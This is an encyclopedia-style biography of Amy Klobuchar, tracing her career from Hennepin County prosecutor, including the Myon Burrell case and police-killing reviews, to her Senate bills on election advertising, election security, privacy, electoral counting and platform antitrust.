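# The career of Amy Klobuchar, from county prosecutor to Senate legislator on technology and elections

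## Law practice and the Hennepin County Attorney's Office, 1982–2006

Amy Klobuchar is a lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented Minnesota in the US Senate since January 2007. She won election as the state's governor on 3 November 2026 and takes office on 4 January 2027.

Klobuchar graduated from Yale in 1982 with a degree in political science. As a student she interned for Walter Mondale, a former Minnesota senator who was then Jimmy Carter's vice president, and he remained a mentor until his death in 2021, according to MPR News' *10 things to know about Minnesota's next Governor Amy Klobuchar* (2026). Her senior thesis traced ten years of political dealing over the Hubert H. Humphrey Metrodome, a sports stadium in Minneapolis. She finished law school at the University of Chicago in 1985, and Waveland Press published the thesis as *Uncovering the Dome* in 1986.

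For more than a decade afterwards she practised at two Minneapolis firms, Dorsey & Whitney and Gray Plant Mooty, and became a partner at both. She specialised in telecommunications regulation, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar elected Minnesota's first woman governor* (2026), and this was her first work on technology policy. Much of that field concerns what regulators may demand of a company whose network its competitors also need, and her later bills on online platforms raised the same question.

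Klobuchar traces her interest in running for office to the birth of her daughter in 1995. The baby could not swallow and had to stay in hospital. Insurers paid for only 24 hours of care for a new mother, so Klobuchar had to leave without her daughter. She argued at the Minnesota Legislature for a bill guaranteeing mothers and newborns 48 hours of hospital care. The state passed it, and President Bill Clinton later signed the same guarantee into federal law. Klobuchar had already run for office briefly in 1994, when she entered the race for Hennepin County attorney and promised to withdraw if the incumbent, Michael Freeman, ran again. She stepped aside after Freeman failed to win the endorsement for governor of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's affiliate of the Democratic Party.

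In Minnesota, a county attorney is the elected official who runs a county's criminal prosecutions, known in many other states as a district attorney. Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, is the state's largest. When Freeman declined another term in 1998, Klobuchar ran again and beat Sheryl Ramstad Hvass, a Republican and former judge, by less than one percentage point. She was the first woman to hold the job. She had prosecuted only six misdemeanour cases, according to the Star Tribune's *Klobuchar's prosecutor past, once an asset, puts her on the defensive* (2019), and she arrived with a 38-page plan for the office. She won re-election unopposed in 2002.

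### Charging, pleas and sentences

The motto of Klobuchar's first campaign was "safe streets, real consequences", according to a CNN review of her 1998 papers, which KVIA carried as *Klobuchar praised 'broken windows' policing and pushed strict crime measures*. "More Trials, More Convictions", the slogan most often attached to the campaign, comes from a section of her website on criminal justice. It described a plan for prosecutors to offer defendants less generous plea deals. More defendants would refuse them, and each lawyer would try at least two to three times as many cases a year. She also promised to monitor the sentences judges imposed and to appeal the lenient ones. For minor crime she endorsed "broken windows" policing, the theory that unpunished vandalism and petty theft lead to worse offences.

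Minneapolis had earned the nickname "Murderapolis" in 1995, and although crime was already falling when Klobuchar took office in 1999, both candidates had campaigned on being tough on crime. She did much of what she had promised. *As a prosecutor in heavily white Minnesota, Amy Klobuchar didn't charge police* (Viebeck and Lee, 2019) reported that she posted prosecutors to police precincts to pursue offences such as cheque forgery, and that her office sought longer sentences than the state guidelines recommended for property offenders with five convictions. Some men who had not paid child support faced felony charges. After a year, the office published a report promoting how much incarceration had increased. The Appeal, a criminal justice publication critical of her, compared the report to an attack advertisement against her.

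The promise to appeal sentences affected immigrants. In 2000 a judge sentenced one immigrant to 364 days because a sentence of 365 days or more would have made deportation likely. Klobuchar's office appealed and got the sentence increased by two days. The Intercept's *When Two Judges Knocked Down Sentences to Protect Immigrants From Deportation* (2020) describes two such appeals, and one of the judges called the office a "water boy" for the immigration authorities.

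Other parts of the record fit the label less well. Her office sent a sitting Court of Appeals judge, Roland Amundson, to prison for stealing from a disabled woman's trust fund. To guard against mistaken identification, it helped write countywide rules for photo line-ups, under which an officer who does not know which picture shows the suspect presents them one at a time. She also worked with the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted prisoners, on a DNA review of old cases. She led the lobbying for a state law that, from 2002, let prosecutors charge repeat drunk drivers with a felony.

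The Vera Institute of Justice, which compiles incarceration data by county, found that the number of prison inmates from Hennepin County rose by 20% during Klobuchar's tenure, and attributed the rise to the harsher sentences she sought. Jacobson (2019), in *Did African-American incarceration drop 65% under Amy Klobuchar?*, calculated from Vera's figures that the imprisonment rate for Black residents fell by about 12%, compared with a 7.6% fall nationally. Both findings can be right because the first counts prisoners of every race, while the second measures Black prisoners against a growing Black working-age population.

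Klobuchar had claimed a much larger drop, of 65%, in a CNN interview in March 2019. Her figure came from Vera's data on local jails. Between 2000 and 2001, the share of jail inmates whose race was recorded as "unknown" roughly tripled, to about half, so a change in record-keeping probably accounts for most of the drop. Jacobson rated the claim false. Even the smaller decline in the prison rate is weak evidence for her policies, since Vera's Jasmine Heiss told Viebeck and Lee that it mirrored a statewide trend. Heiss said the county's gap between Black and white imprisonment was nearly four times the national average. Nearly two-thirds of the people the office sent to state prison were African American, in a county where African Americans made up about a tenth of the population, according to APM Reports' *Klobuchar didn't prosecute controversial police killings or brutality cases* (2019).

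### The Burrell case

The prosecution of Myon Burrell was the murder case Klobuchar cited most often as a politician, and it later did her the most damage. On 22 November 2002 a stray bullet killed Tyesha Edwards, an 11-year-old Black girl, while she was doing homework in her family's house in south Minneapolis. The apparent target was Timothy Oliver, a teenage gang member standing outside the house next door. Four days later police arrested Burrell, who was 16 and also Black. Two older men, Ike Tyson and Hans Williams, pleaded guilty, and Burrell went to trial in April 2003. Oliver was the only eyewitness to name him. The jury convicted Burrell, and in June the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

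Klobuchar did not try the case herself, but she refused to let Burrell attend his mother's funeral and called him a threat to society, according to MPR News' *In Klobuchar's past, questions linger about a teen jailed for life* (2020). His mother had died in a car crash the day before his indictment, on her way home from visiting him.

In May 2005 the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed Burrell's conviction. Justice Anderson (2005), in *State of Minnesota, Respondent, vs. Myon Demarlo Burrell, Appellant*, described an interrogation of almost three hours in which Burrell asked for his mother 13 times, ten of them after police had read him his rights. The court held that he had not validly waived those rights and that the jury should not have seen the videotape. It also faulted the trial judge for letting a psychiatrist vouch for the truthfulness of a jail informant who had admitted on the stand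 that he sometimes heard voices.

All of this happened while Klobuchar ran the office, and she stayed for another nineteen months after the reversal. Freeman had returned as county attorney by the time of the retrial. In late 2007 Burrell chose to be tried by a judge without a jury, and the judge found him guilty. In May 2008 he was sentenced to life plus five years for the murder, up from life plus one in the first sentence. The state Supreme Court ruled in August 2009 that a second sentence could not be harsher than the first, as MPR News' *Tyesha Edwards' killer gets new sentence* (2009) reported.

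Klobuchar had used Tyesha's story in television advertisements for her Senate campaigns, and she told it again in a presidential debate in September 2019 as proof that she had sought justice for Black families. In January 2020, the Associated Press published a year-long investigation by Robin McDowell, with APM Reports, the investigative unit of American Public Media. Oliver, who had since died, had given conflicting accounts. In one, he recognised a hooded gunman firing from behind a five-foot wall 120 feet away. Police had no gun, fingerprints or DNA. They never obtained the surveillance tape from the shop where Burrell said he had been, or interviewed two people he said he met there. A video showed the lead detective offering $500 for each name, even if the information was hearsay. Several jail informants had recanted, and Tyson swore that he had fired the shots and that Burrell was not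 present.

Klobuchar's campaign replied that two courts had convicted Burrell, the second after she had left the office, and that a court should review any new evidence immediately. She told Fox News that she "didn't know about this new evidence until I saw the report". *Explaining Amy Klobuchar's role in the newly investigated conviction of Myon Burrell* (McCarthy, 2020) quotes this remark alongside a list of problems her office would have known about. Anderson's opinion confirms part of that list. The November 2002 criminal complaint included Tyson's statement that he had fired the gun several times. Before the 2003 trial, her prosecutors asked the judge to exclude witnesses who said they had heard Tyson clear Burrell. The judge excluded them, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling. Tyson had also testified, when he pleaded guilty, that Burrell was the shooter.

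Freeman defended both the verdict and Klobuchar. In *The murder of 11-year-old Tyesha Edwards by Myon Burrell* (2020), the Hennepin County Attorney's Office stated that only the two alibi witnesses were new, that the man the detective paid had not testified at either trial, and that Klobuchar had given "no input" to the second prosecution. But in December 2020 an outside panel of legal experts found that police had shown "tunnel vision" and had played down or ignored evidence that might have cleared Burrell. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, the panel said this raised "significant questions regarding whether Burrell was involved".

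A week later the Minnesota Board of Pardons (2020) cut Burrell's life sentence to 20 years and let him serve the remainder under supervision outside prison. He had served 18 years. PBS reported that the board refused him a pardon, so his conviction stood. Racket, a Minneapolis news site, counts his as the first of two high-profile homicide convictions from Klobuchar's tenure that the authorities later repudiated. The other was Marvin Haynes's, and the same prosecutor had handled both cases.

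### Police killings and grand juries

The other main criticism is that she let grand juries decide whether to charge officers in deaths involving police. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that meets in secret, hears only the evidence the prosecutor presents, and decides whether to charge someone. APM Reports counted 29 people who died at the hands of police or in custody in the county while she was its attorney, 25 of them shot. The Star Tribune's *Amy Klobuchar's years as prosecutor get a hard new look* (2020) puts the number of deaths at 30. According to APM Reports, she sent all but one of the deaths to grand juries, and no officer faced charges.

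APM Reports judged most of the deaths uncontroversial, but two led people to appeal directly to Klobuchar. Christopher Burns died in November 2002 after officers put him in a neck hold at his home. The medical examiner ruled the death a homicide, activists protested outside her office, and a grand jury found the killing justified. The city later paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit. In 2004 an officer shot 15-year-old Courtney Williams and said the boy had pointed a gun. Police found a pellet gun. His mother, Tahisha Williams Brewer, wrote to Klobuchar asking her to make the decision herself "and then be accountable to the people for it". Klobuchar did not answer her directly, and a grand jury cleared the officer.

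Klobuchar argued in 2002 that the community needed such deaths "reviewed by citizens". Defenders of using grand juries add that county attorneys have a conflict of interest because they depend on the police for their other cases, but the same prosecutor chooses what the grand jury hears. Nearly every Minnesota county attorney also used grand juries in these cases, and prosecutors elsewhere were no more inclined to charge officers. In Los Angeles, the district attorney brought no case over any of the city's 442 police shootings between 2001 and 2005. Robert Bennett, a Minneapolis lawyer who has won large settlements against the police, called the criticism of Klobuchar unfair because prosecutors then had no body-camera or squad-car video with which to test an officer's account. Michelle Gross, who led the protests, told the Star Tribune that activists had raised the objection at the time and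 that Klobuchar "never met with us". Other prosecutors' conduct therefore supports the defence that standards have changed, but Klobuchar did hear the case against grand juries while she could still act on it.

Freeman stopped using grand juries for police shootings in 2016 and began deciding those cases himself. Klobuchar came to agree with that approach. She told Viebeck and Lee in 2019 that she wished she had taken more "individual responsibility", and in 2020 she said of her own use of grand juries in such cases, "I think that was wrong now," Essence reported.

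She made that last remark after the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd in May 2020, when many outlets wrongly reported that she had once declined to prosecute Chauvin over an earlier death. Chauvin was one of the officers involved in a fatal shooting in October 2006, while Klobuchar was still county attorney and running for the Senate. Her last day in the office was 31 December, and under Freeman the case went to a grand jury, which recommended no charges. The office told *The New York Times* that she "had no involvement in the prosecution", a statement that The Western Journal (2020) printed when it corrected its own story.

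### The Senate's committees

In the Senate, which Klobuchar joined in January 2007, committees decide the fate of most bills. A committee's chair, who leads its majority-party members, sets the agenda and can leave a bill off it. The ranking member is the minority party's most senior member on the committee. A bill normally goes through a markup, a meeting where the committee amends it and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. It then needs floor time, which the majority leader controls, and usually 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Sponsors can avoid both requirements by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block this by objecting. Three committees matter most to Klobuchar's work on technology and elections. Commerce, Science, and Transportation oversees communications networks, the internet and consumer protection. Judiciary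 covers antitrust law, copyright, criminal law and the confirmation of federal judges. Rules and Administration handles federal election law and the running of the Senate.

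## The Senate and the presidential campaign, 2007–2020

Klobuchar ran for the Senate in 2006, after the Democratic incumbent, Mark Dayton, decided not to run again. She beat Mark Kennedy, a Republican congressman, by 58% to 38% and became the first woman elected to the Senate from Minnesota. The governor had appointed Muriel Humphrey to one of the state's seats in 1978, after the death of her husband, Hubert Humphrey. Klobuchar won re-election in 2012 with 65% of the vote, carrying all but two of the state's 87 counties, and in 2018 by 24 points.

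### Phones, rural service and streaming

Her early technology bills were mostly about consumer protection. In 2007 she and Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, introduced the Cell Phone Consumer Empowerment Act. Mobile carriers charged customers a flat fee for leaving a two-year contract early, and the bill would have made carriers reduce the fee as the contract ran. When Verizon doubled its fee for smartphone customers to $350 in 2009, she proposed capping such fees at the discount the customer had received on the phone. Congress passed neither bill, but soon after the first was introduced, the big carriers began reducing their fees over the life of a contract.

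In 2014, Klobuchar introduced a bill against smartphone theft that would have required every phone sold in the country to have a "kill switch", which lets the owner wipe and disable a stolen phone remotely. The bill did not pass, but Minnesota enacted the first state kill-switch law that year, and the main manufacturers promised to install the feature voluntarily.

Klobuchar had more success with rural phone service. Long-distance carriers were routing calls through low-cost intermediary companies, and many calls to rural numbers never connected. A law she sponsored, signed by President Donald Trump in February 2018, required the intermediaries to register with the Federal Communications Commission and meet quality standards. For rural broadband, she wanted a "dig once" rule, under which crews on federally funded highway projects would lay empty pipe for cables while the ground was open.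 Congress adopted a weaker version in 2018 that required states to coordinate roadworks with broadband companies but did not require anyone to lay the pipe. *The New York Times* nicknamed her "The Senator of Small Things" for her consumer work, and she replied that she did not view these things as small.

Her 2011 copyright bill provoked a much stronger reaction. Selling pirated copies of films on a large scale could already be a felony, but streaming them without permission was only a misdemeanour. Klobuchar introduced the Commercial Felony Streaming Act with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. The bill proposed up to five years in prison for people who illegally streamed copyrighted work for financial gain at least ten times in 180 days, if the value exceeded a set threshold. The Judiciary Committee approved it that June.

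That autumn the activist group Fight for the Future argued that the bill could imprison people who posted videos of themselves singing other people's songs, as Justin Bieber had done before he was famous. Bieber told a radio interviewer that Klobuchar should be locked up instead. Her office answered that the bill was aimed at commercial pirates. The bill's condition about financial gain supports that reading, though it was less clear how the condition applied to amateur videos that carried advertising. The House's Stop Online Piracy Act included a similar provision. Congressional leaders shelved that act in January 2012 after Wikipedia and other sites blacked out their pages in protest. Klobuchar's bill never reached the Senate floor. In December 2020 Congress made illegal streaming a felony, but only for people who run piracy services.

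### The Honest Ads Act

By 2017 Klobuchar was the ranking member of the Rules Committee, and Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election had made online platforms part of that committee's business. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Election Security* (2019), she described two Russian operations "with the same intent", hacking and social media propaganda. She had a separate bill for each. She said Russian hackers had got into voter databases in Illinois and attacked companies that make voting software. Her example of the propaganda was a Facebook advertisement, paid for in roubles and aimed at African Americans, that told people they could vote for Hillary Clinton by text message. Nobody in the Senate saw it until months after the election.

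The Honest Ads Act dealt with the advertising. Klobuchar introduced it on 19 October 2017 with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican. It extended a 2002 campaign finance law, which McCain had helped write, covering "electioneering communications". These are television and radio ads that name a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary and, in congressional races, reach the voters concerned. Internet ads fell outside the definition. The sponsors' guide to the bill, *Section by Section* from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, sets out four changes:

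- **Definition.** Paid online ads would count as electioneering communications. They would count even if they did not target the candidate's own electorate.
- **Disclaimer.** Online ads would have to state clearly who paid for them. Where an ad had no room for the full statement, it could give the payer's name and an easy way to find the rest. The U.S. Senate's *Honest Ads Act* (2019), the text of a later version, suggests what would be clear enough: lettering as large as most of the ad's text, at least three seconds of speech in an audio ad, and both writing and speech in a video.
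- **Public file.** Any platform with at least 50 million unique monthly visitors for most of the previous year would have to keep a public record of political ads from each buyer who sought more than $500 worth in a year. The record would include a copy of the ad, the audience it targeted, the average rate charged and the buyer's contact details. The platform would have to keep it for at least four years.
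- **Foreign buyers.** Broadcasters and cable companies, as well as online platforms, would have to make reasonable efforts to stop foreign nationals from buying election ads.

The public file covered far more ads than the other provisions did. An electioneering communication names a candidate shortly before an election, but the file included ads run at any time of year about any "national legislative issue of public importance". A narrower rule would have missed much of what Russia did. Facebook had found roughly 3,000 ads that Russian entities bought for $100,000, and it said the ads focused on divisive social and political messages.

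The same breadth drew the main objections. In *So-Called "Honest Ads Act" Is Dishonest About Its Effects*, a brief for the Institute for Free Speech, Wang compared that $100,000 with the $1.4 billion spent on online political advertising in 2016 and concluded that Americans had bought 99.99% of the ads the bill would regulate. Wang also warned that opponents could use the file to harass small movements such as the Tea Party or Black Lives Matter. *The Dramatic Domestic Effects of the Proposed Honest Ads Act* (2017), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, pointed out that an ad shown only in South Florida could count as electioneering in Kentucky if it mentioned Senator Mitch McConnell.

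Wang's percentage is based on the purchases one company had found by then, so it may understate the foreign share. But it shows that the bill would mostly have produced information about domestic politics. Klobuchar usually said the bill would hold online ads to the rules for television, radio and newspapers. As Wang noted, newspapers had no duty to keep a public file, so in that respect the bill was stricter on the internet than on print. The bill did not cover unpaid posts by Russian staff pretending to be Americans, which Klobuchar described at length in her speech.

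The bill's main problem in the Senate was its almost total lack of Republican support. ProPublica's *Honest Ads Act* lists 32 cosponsors, of whom only John McCain was a Republican, and one action after the bill's introduction, a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in June 2018. McCain died that August, and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, by then the Judiciary Committee's Republican chair, took his place on the 2019 version. The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2019) records that Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass it on 22 October 2019 and that John Thune, the second-ranking Republican, objected on behalf of colleagues he did not name. He said they opposed either the bill's current form or the attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in 2023.

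The platforms voluntarily adopted some of the bill's requirements. Facebook announced on 6 April 2018 that it would endorse the bill and apply its disclosure rules. Three days later Klobuchar and Warner pressed Google and Twitter to do the same (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Klobuchar Call on Google, Twitter to Comply*, 2018), and Twitter endorsed the bill the next day. Facebook and Twitter introduced disclosure requirements in May. That autumn reporters from Vice News tested Facebook's system. Facebook checked their identities and US addresses but let them post divisive ads and lie about who had paid. Klobuchar and Warner wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain (*Warner, Klobuchar Urge Zuckerberg to Address Loopholes in Facebook's Ads Transparency Tool*, 2018). A legal duty to keep accurate records would have allowed penalties for such lies, although platforms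 would still have depended on buyers for most of the information.

### The Secure Elections Act

Klobuchar's bill against election hacking had much broader support. She and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced the Secure Elections Act in December 2017. According to the Office of Sen. Amy Klobuchar's *Bill would protect against foreign interference of future elections* (2017), the bill as introduced required little of the states. The Department of Homeland Security would promptly share warnings with state and local election offices, and state officials would get security clearances so they could read classified warnings. Independent experts would write voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, and states could apply for grants to replace voting machines. The Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Intelligence Committee joined as cosponsors in March 2018.

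By August, Klobuchar and Roy Blunt, the Republican chair of the Rules Committee, had written a stricter substitute for the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Elections Act*. The substitute required every state to audit each federal election, including primaries, by inspecting a random sample of marked ballots large enough to give "high statistical confidence" in the result. The audits would start in November 2020, or two years later for states with good cause. Klobuchar said the bill would require all states to have a paper backup. The text explicitly required one only for voting equipment bought with federal grants, but every state would have needed marked ballots to carry out the audits.

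The Rules Committee canceled its markup of the election security bill on 22 August 2018, the day it was scheduled. Roll Call's *Senate Panel Abruptly Cancels Markup of Election Security Bill* (2018) reported that Richard Shelby, a senior Republican on the committee, objected to a larger federal role in elections. Jim Condos, Vermont's secretary of state and the president of the national association of secretaries of state, had told senators in June that audits were critical, but he now called the audit requirement an unfunded mandate because auditing primaries would add costs and some states would need new laws. Klobuchar had planned an amendment to provide $250 million for the audits, but Republicans opposed the funding. SC Media's *White House pans Election Security Act* reported that the White House could not support moving power from the states to Washington and said Homeland Security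 already had all the authority it needed.

Some election security advocates thought the new text was too weak. It did not require officials to check paper ballots by hand, so an audit could rely on digital images of them. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, warned that hacked computers could supply false files. Klobuchar told the Star Tribune, in *Amy Klobuchar's Secure Elections Act stalls in the U.S. Senate* (2018), that the changes were a compromise to get the bill passed and that "the White House and Republican leadership" had "gut-punched" its supporters. A year later she said that Majority Leader McConnell and the White House's lawyer had telephoned Republican senators to ask them not to support the bill. The committee said too few Republicans backed the bill for it to reach the floor. Both accounts may be true, since such calls would have reduced Republican support, but the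 secretaries of state had objected publicly before the markup was due. Congress had already given the states $380 million for election security in March 2018, without requiring audits.

### Facebook and the privacy bill

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. Klobuchar and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Judiciary Committee to call Zuckerberg to testify. He testified on 10 April at a joint hearing of the Judiciary and Commerce committees, and Klobuchar was a member of both.

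Klobuchar compared the affair to a burglary and told Zuckerberg the law needed to be as sophisticated as his products. She asked whether the 87 million people whose data had leaked overlapped with the 126 million who had seen content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the fake accounts. Zuckerberg said a connection was "entirely possible", according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Sen. Amy Klobuchar queries Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg on privacy*. When she asked whether he would support a rule requiring companies to tell users about a breach within 72 hours, he said it made sense to him.

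Two weeks later she and Kennedy introduced a privacy bill that included the 72-hour rule. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect that May, had the same deadline, but for telling regulators rather than users. The bill would also have let people opt out of data tracking and collection, let them see what a company had already gathered about them, and required terms of service in plain language. It did not advance in 2018 or after she reintroduced it in 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *New Privacy Bill Provides Opt Out Rights and New Data Security Requirements* (2021). At a Commerce Committee hearing in 2019, Klobuchar told industry representatives that their companies had been lobbying against such legislation for years, and that this was why states were passing their own privacy laws. She complained that for the companies "it's never right enough", according to her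 office's *At Commerce Committee Hearing, Klobuchar Highlights the Need to Protect Consumers*.

### The presidential campaign

Klobuchar announced her candidacy for president on 10 February 2019, at a rally in Minneapolis. She called for "digital rules of the road" on privacy and said that big technology companies had been telling people not to worry while mining their data. She also promised to connect every household to the internet by 2022. A month later, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, she suggested taxing technology companies when they sell users' personal data, which would require them to disclose the sales. She presented this as an idea rather than a finished plan and gave no rate. In the October debate she promoted the Honest Ads Act, a week before Thune blocked it.

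As the campaign began, BuzzFeed News reported, based on emails and interviews with former employees, that Klobuchar frequently abused and humiliated her staff. Others told its reporters that she was fair and effective. Politico had reported that 36% of her staff left each year between 2011 and 2016, the highest turnover of any senator's office, though the figure does not show why they left. In reply, 61 former staff members signed an open letter that called her a "mentor and friend". Klobuchar acknowledged that she could be a tough boss. The letter is good evidence that many people valued working for her, but it does not contradict others' accounts of mistreatment.

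Klobuchar ran as a moderate who would tell voters when she thought a proposal was unrealistic, and she opposed free four-year college for all. *The New York Times* endorsed her jointly with Elizabeth Warren in January 2020. In Iowa on 3 February she came fifth, with 12% and one delegate. After a strong debate four days later she raised $3 million in 48 hours, and on 11 February she had her best result of the campaign, finishing third in New Hampshire with just under 20%, ahead of Warren and Joe Biden. She then came sixth in Nevada, with 4% of the county delegates, and sixth in South Carolina, with 3% of the vote.

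The website FiveThirtyEight attributed her defeat to weak support among non-white voters and to competition from other moderates, chiefly Biden and Pete Buttigieg. MinnPost, a Minnesota news site, noted that she had spent so much in Iowa that she had little left for later contests. The Burrell investigation, published days before the Iowa vote, had also led Minneapolis civil rights groups to call on her to suspend her campaign. She withdrew on 2 March, the day before Minnesota and 13 other states voted, and flew to Dallas to endorse Biden. His campaign later considered her for vice president, but on 18 June, less than a month after George Floyd's murder, she withdrew from consideration and said that Biden should choose a woman of colour.

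## Chairing the Rules Committee and the antitrust subcommittee, 2021–2024

Biden's victory in November 2020 and two Georgia runoff elections in January 2021 gave Democrats control of the Senate. Klobuchar, until then the ranking member of the Rules Committee, became its chair on 3 February 2021 and held the post until 3 January 2025. During the same years she chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on antitrust. As Rules chair, she could put her own election bills to a committee vote, but most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats never held more than 51 seats.

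### The electoral count

On 6 January 2021 Klobuchar served as one of four tellers, the members of Congress who read out and tally the states' electoral votes. Republicans objected to Arizona's result, and each chamber withdrew to debate it. A crowd of Trump's supporters then broke into the Capitol. The Senate returned that evening and rejected the Arizona objection by 93 votes to 6. It later rejected an objection to Pennsylvania's result by 92 to 7. In the early hours of 7 January Klobuchar, Roy Blunt and Vice President Mike Pence walked back through the damaged building to the House with the boxes of certificates, and Congress finished the count.

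As chair, Klobuchar investigated the security failures of the January 6 attack on the Capitol with Blunt and the leaders of the Homeland Security Committee. The chief of the Capitol Police had needed a board's approval to request the National Guard. She and Blunt wrote a bill to let the chief request the Guard directly in an emergency, and it became law in December 2021.

Klobuchar's Rules Committee split 9–9 in May 2021 on the For the People Act, a Democratic bill that included the Honest Ads Act and would have set national rules for voter registration, early voting and campaign finance. Republicans blocked it on the Senate floor. They also blocked the narrower Freedom to Vote Act, which she introduced that September.

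The bill that passed dealt only with how Congress counts electoral votes. Trump had pressed Pence to reject votes from states that Biden won, or to send them back. Pence refused, but the Electoral Count Act of 1887, still in force, was vague about his powers. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, led the group of senators who wrote the Electoral Count Reform Act. Klobuchar held a hearing on it in August 2022 and prepared the committee's amended version with Blunt.

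The act makes the vice president's role in the count purely ministerial, with no power to settle disputes over electors. One senator and one representative used to be enough to force a debate on a state's votes, but an objection now needs a fifth of the members of each chamber. About a dozen senators had planned to object in 2021, short of the 20 the act requires. The only permitted grounds for an objection are a defect in a state's certification of its electors or in an elector's own vote. Each state's governor, or another official whom state law names in advance, must certify a single slate. Candidates can take disputes over certification to a three-judge federal court, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The act also repealed an 1845 provision that let a legislature appoint electors after election day if the voters had "failed to make a choice".

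The Rules Committee approved the bill 14–1 on 27 September 2022. McConnell voted for it, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the Arizona objection in the Senate, cast the only vote against. Congress passed it in December as part of a large spending package, which Biden signed on 29 December.

### The case for stronger antitrust law

Klobuchar published *Antitrust: Taking on Monopoly Power from the Gilded Age to the Digital Age* in April 2021. The book begins with the farmers and workers whose anger at railroads and industrial trusts led to the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law. Klobuchar argues that judges have weakened that law and its successors since the 1970s by adopting the view that antitrust should protect consumers mainly from higher prices and lower output. That view is associated with Robert Bork and the University of Chicago, where she studied law. She adds that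 Congress meanwhile gave the enforcement agencies too little money to take on large companies. She blames the resulting concentration for higher prices, lower wages and fewer new businesses, in industries from farm seed to online search. She concludes that Congress should rewrite the statutes instead of waiting for the courts to change their minds.

She had introduced a bill to do so that February. Federal law bans mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition. Her bill would have banned those that created an appreciable risk of "materially" lessening it, defined as by more than a trivial amount, according to *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes, 2022), a Congressional Research Service analysis. The bill covered the whole economy and never got a committee vote. In October she and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, turned to a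 narrower target.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Their bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, was meant to stop the largest platforms from self-preferencing, or favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. The committee's version (U.S. Senate, 2022) applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users, or 100,000 monthly business users, in the United States. The platform also needed either a billion monthly users worldwide or a large owner, meaning a publicly traded company with US sales or a stock market value above $550 billion, or a private company with annual earnings above $30 billion. Finally, it had to be a "critical trading partner", able to restrict or seriously impede a business's access to its customers or to the tools it needed to serve them. Sykes expected the bill to cover Facebook, Google Search, Amazon's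 marketplace, Apple's App Store, Microsoft Windows and TikTok, among others, depending on how courts read that phrase.

The bill listed ten banned practices. For three of them, the government had to prove that the conduct would "materially harm competition":

- favouring the platform's own products over those of other businesses on it;
- limiting other businesses' ability to compete with those products;
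- enforcing the terms of service differently against similar businesses.

The government did not have to prove harm for the other seven, but a company could escape liability by proving that there was none:

- restricting rivals' access to software or hardware features that the platform's own products use;
- making access or good placement depend on buying the platform's other services;
- using a business's non-public data to compete against it;
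- keeping businesses from the data that their own activity generates;
- stopping users from uninstalling preinstalled apps or changing default settings;
- ranking or displaying the platform's own products more favourably than neutral standards would;
- retaliating against anyone who takes concerns to law enforcement.

A company could defend any of the ten by proving that its conduct was narrowly tailored and reasonably necessary to obey the law, to protect safety, privacy or security, or to maintain or substantially enhance the platform's core functions. Only the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could sue. Penalties could reach 15% of the company's US revenue for the period of the violation.

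Amazon's "Buy Box" shows how this would have worked. When several merchants sell the same item, the Buy Box button puts one merchant's offer in the shopper's cart. Amazon chooses which offer gets the button, on grounds such as price and reliable delivery, and its own offers compete with those of independent merchants. Suppose an independent merchant sells a kettle for less than Amazon and delivers it just as reliably, but Amazon's software gives Amazon the button anyway. Under the first ban, the government would have to show that this practice materially harmed competition, which would be hard for one kettle and easier for a pattern across thousands of products. Under the ban on unfair ranking and display, the government would only have to show that Amazon had departed from neutral treatment, and Amazon would then have to prove that competition had not suffered. Amazon could also argue that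 it had passed over the merchant for safety reasons, such as a record of selling faulty kettles. If Amazon's offer was in fact better, some scholars whom Sykes cites would say there was no self-preferencing.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16–6 on 20 January 2022. In a statement that day, Klobuchar's office listed five Republican cosponsors besides Grassley and endorsements from companies including Spotify, Yelp and Roku. Klobuchar said the bill would give small businesses a chance to succeed online and give consumers more choice.

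Opponents said that opening phones and other systems to rivals would endanger users' security and privacy. Apple called an early version of the defences "a nearly insurmountable test". Klobuchar responded with a redraft on 25 May. It let platforms refuse access that would create a significant cybersecurity risk, required conduct to be "reasonably" rather than "narrowly" tailored, and cut the maximum penalty to 10% of US revenue. Critics replied that companies often protect users with several overlapping measures, and that a regulator could still call one of them unnecessary.

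Amazon said the bill threatened Prime, its subscription with fast delivery. It feared it could no longer require merchants who sell through Prime to use its warehouses and delivery service, and so could not guarantee prompt delivery. But the committee's version already protected companies from liability arising "solely" from offering a paid subscription that benefits users. The warning that the bill would outlaw Prime is therefore hard to defend, although Sykes noted that "solely" might leave Amazon open to lawsuits over how it ran the programme.

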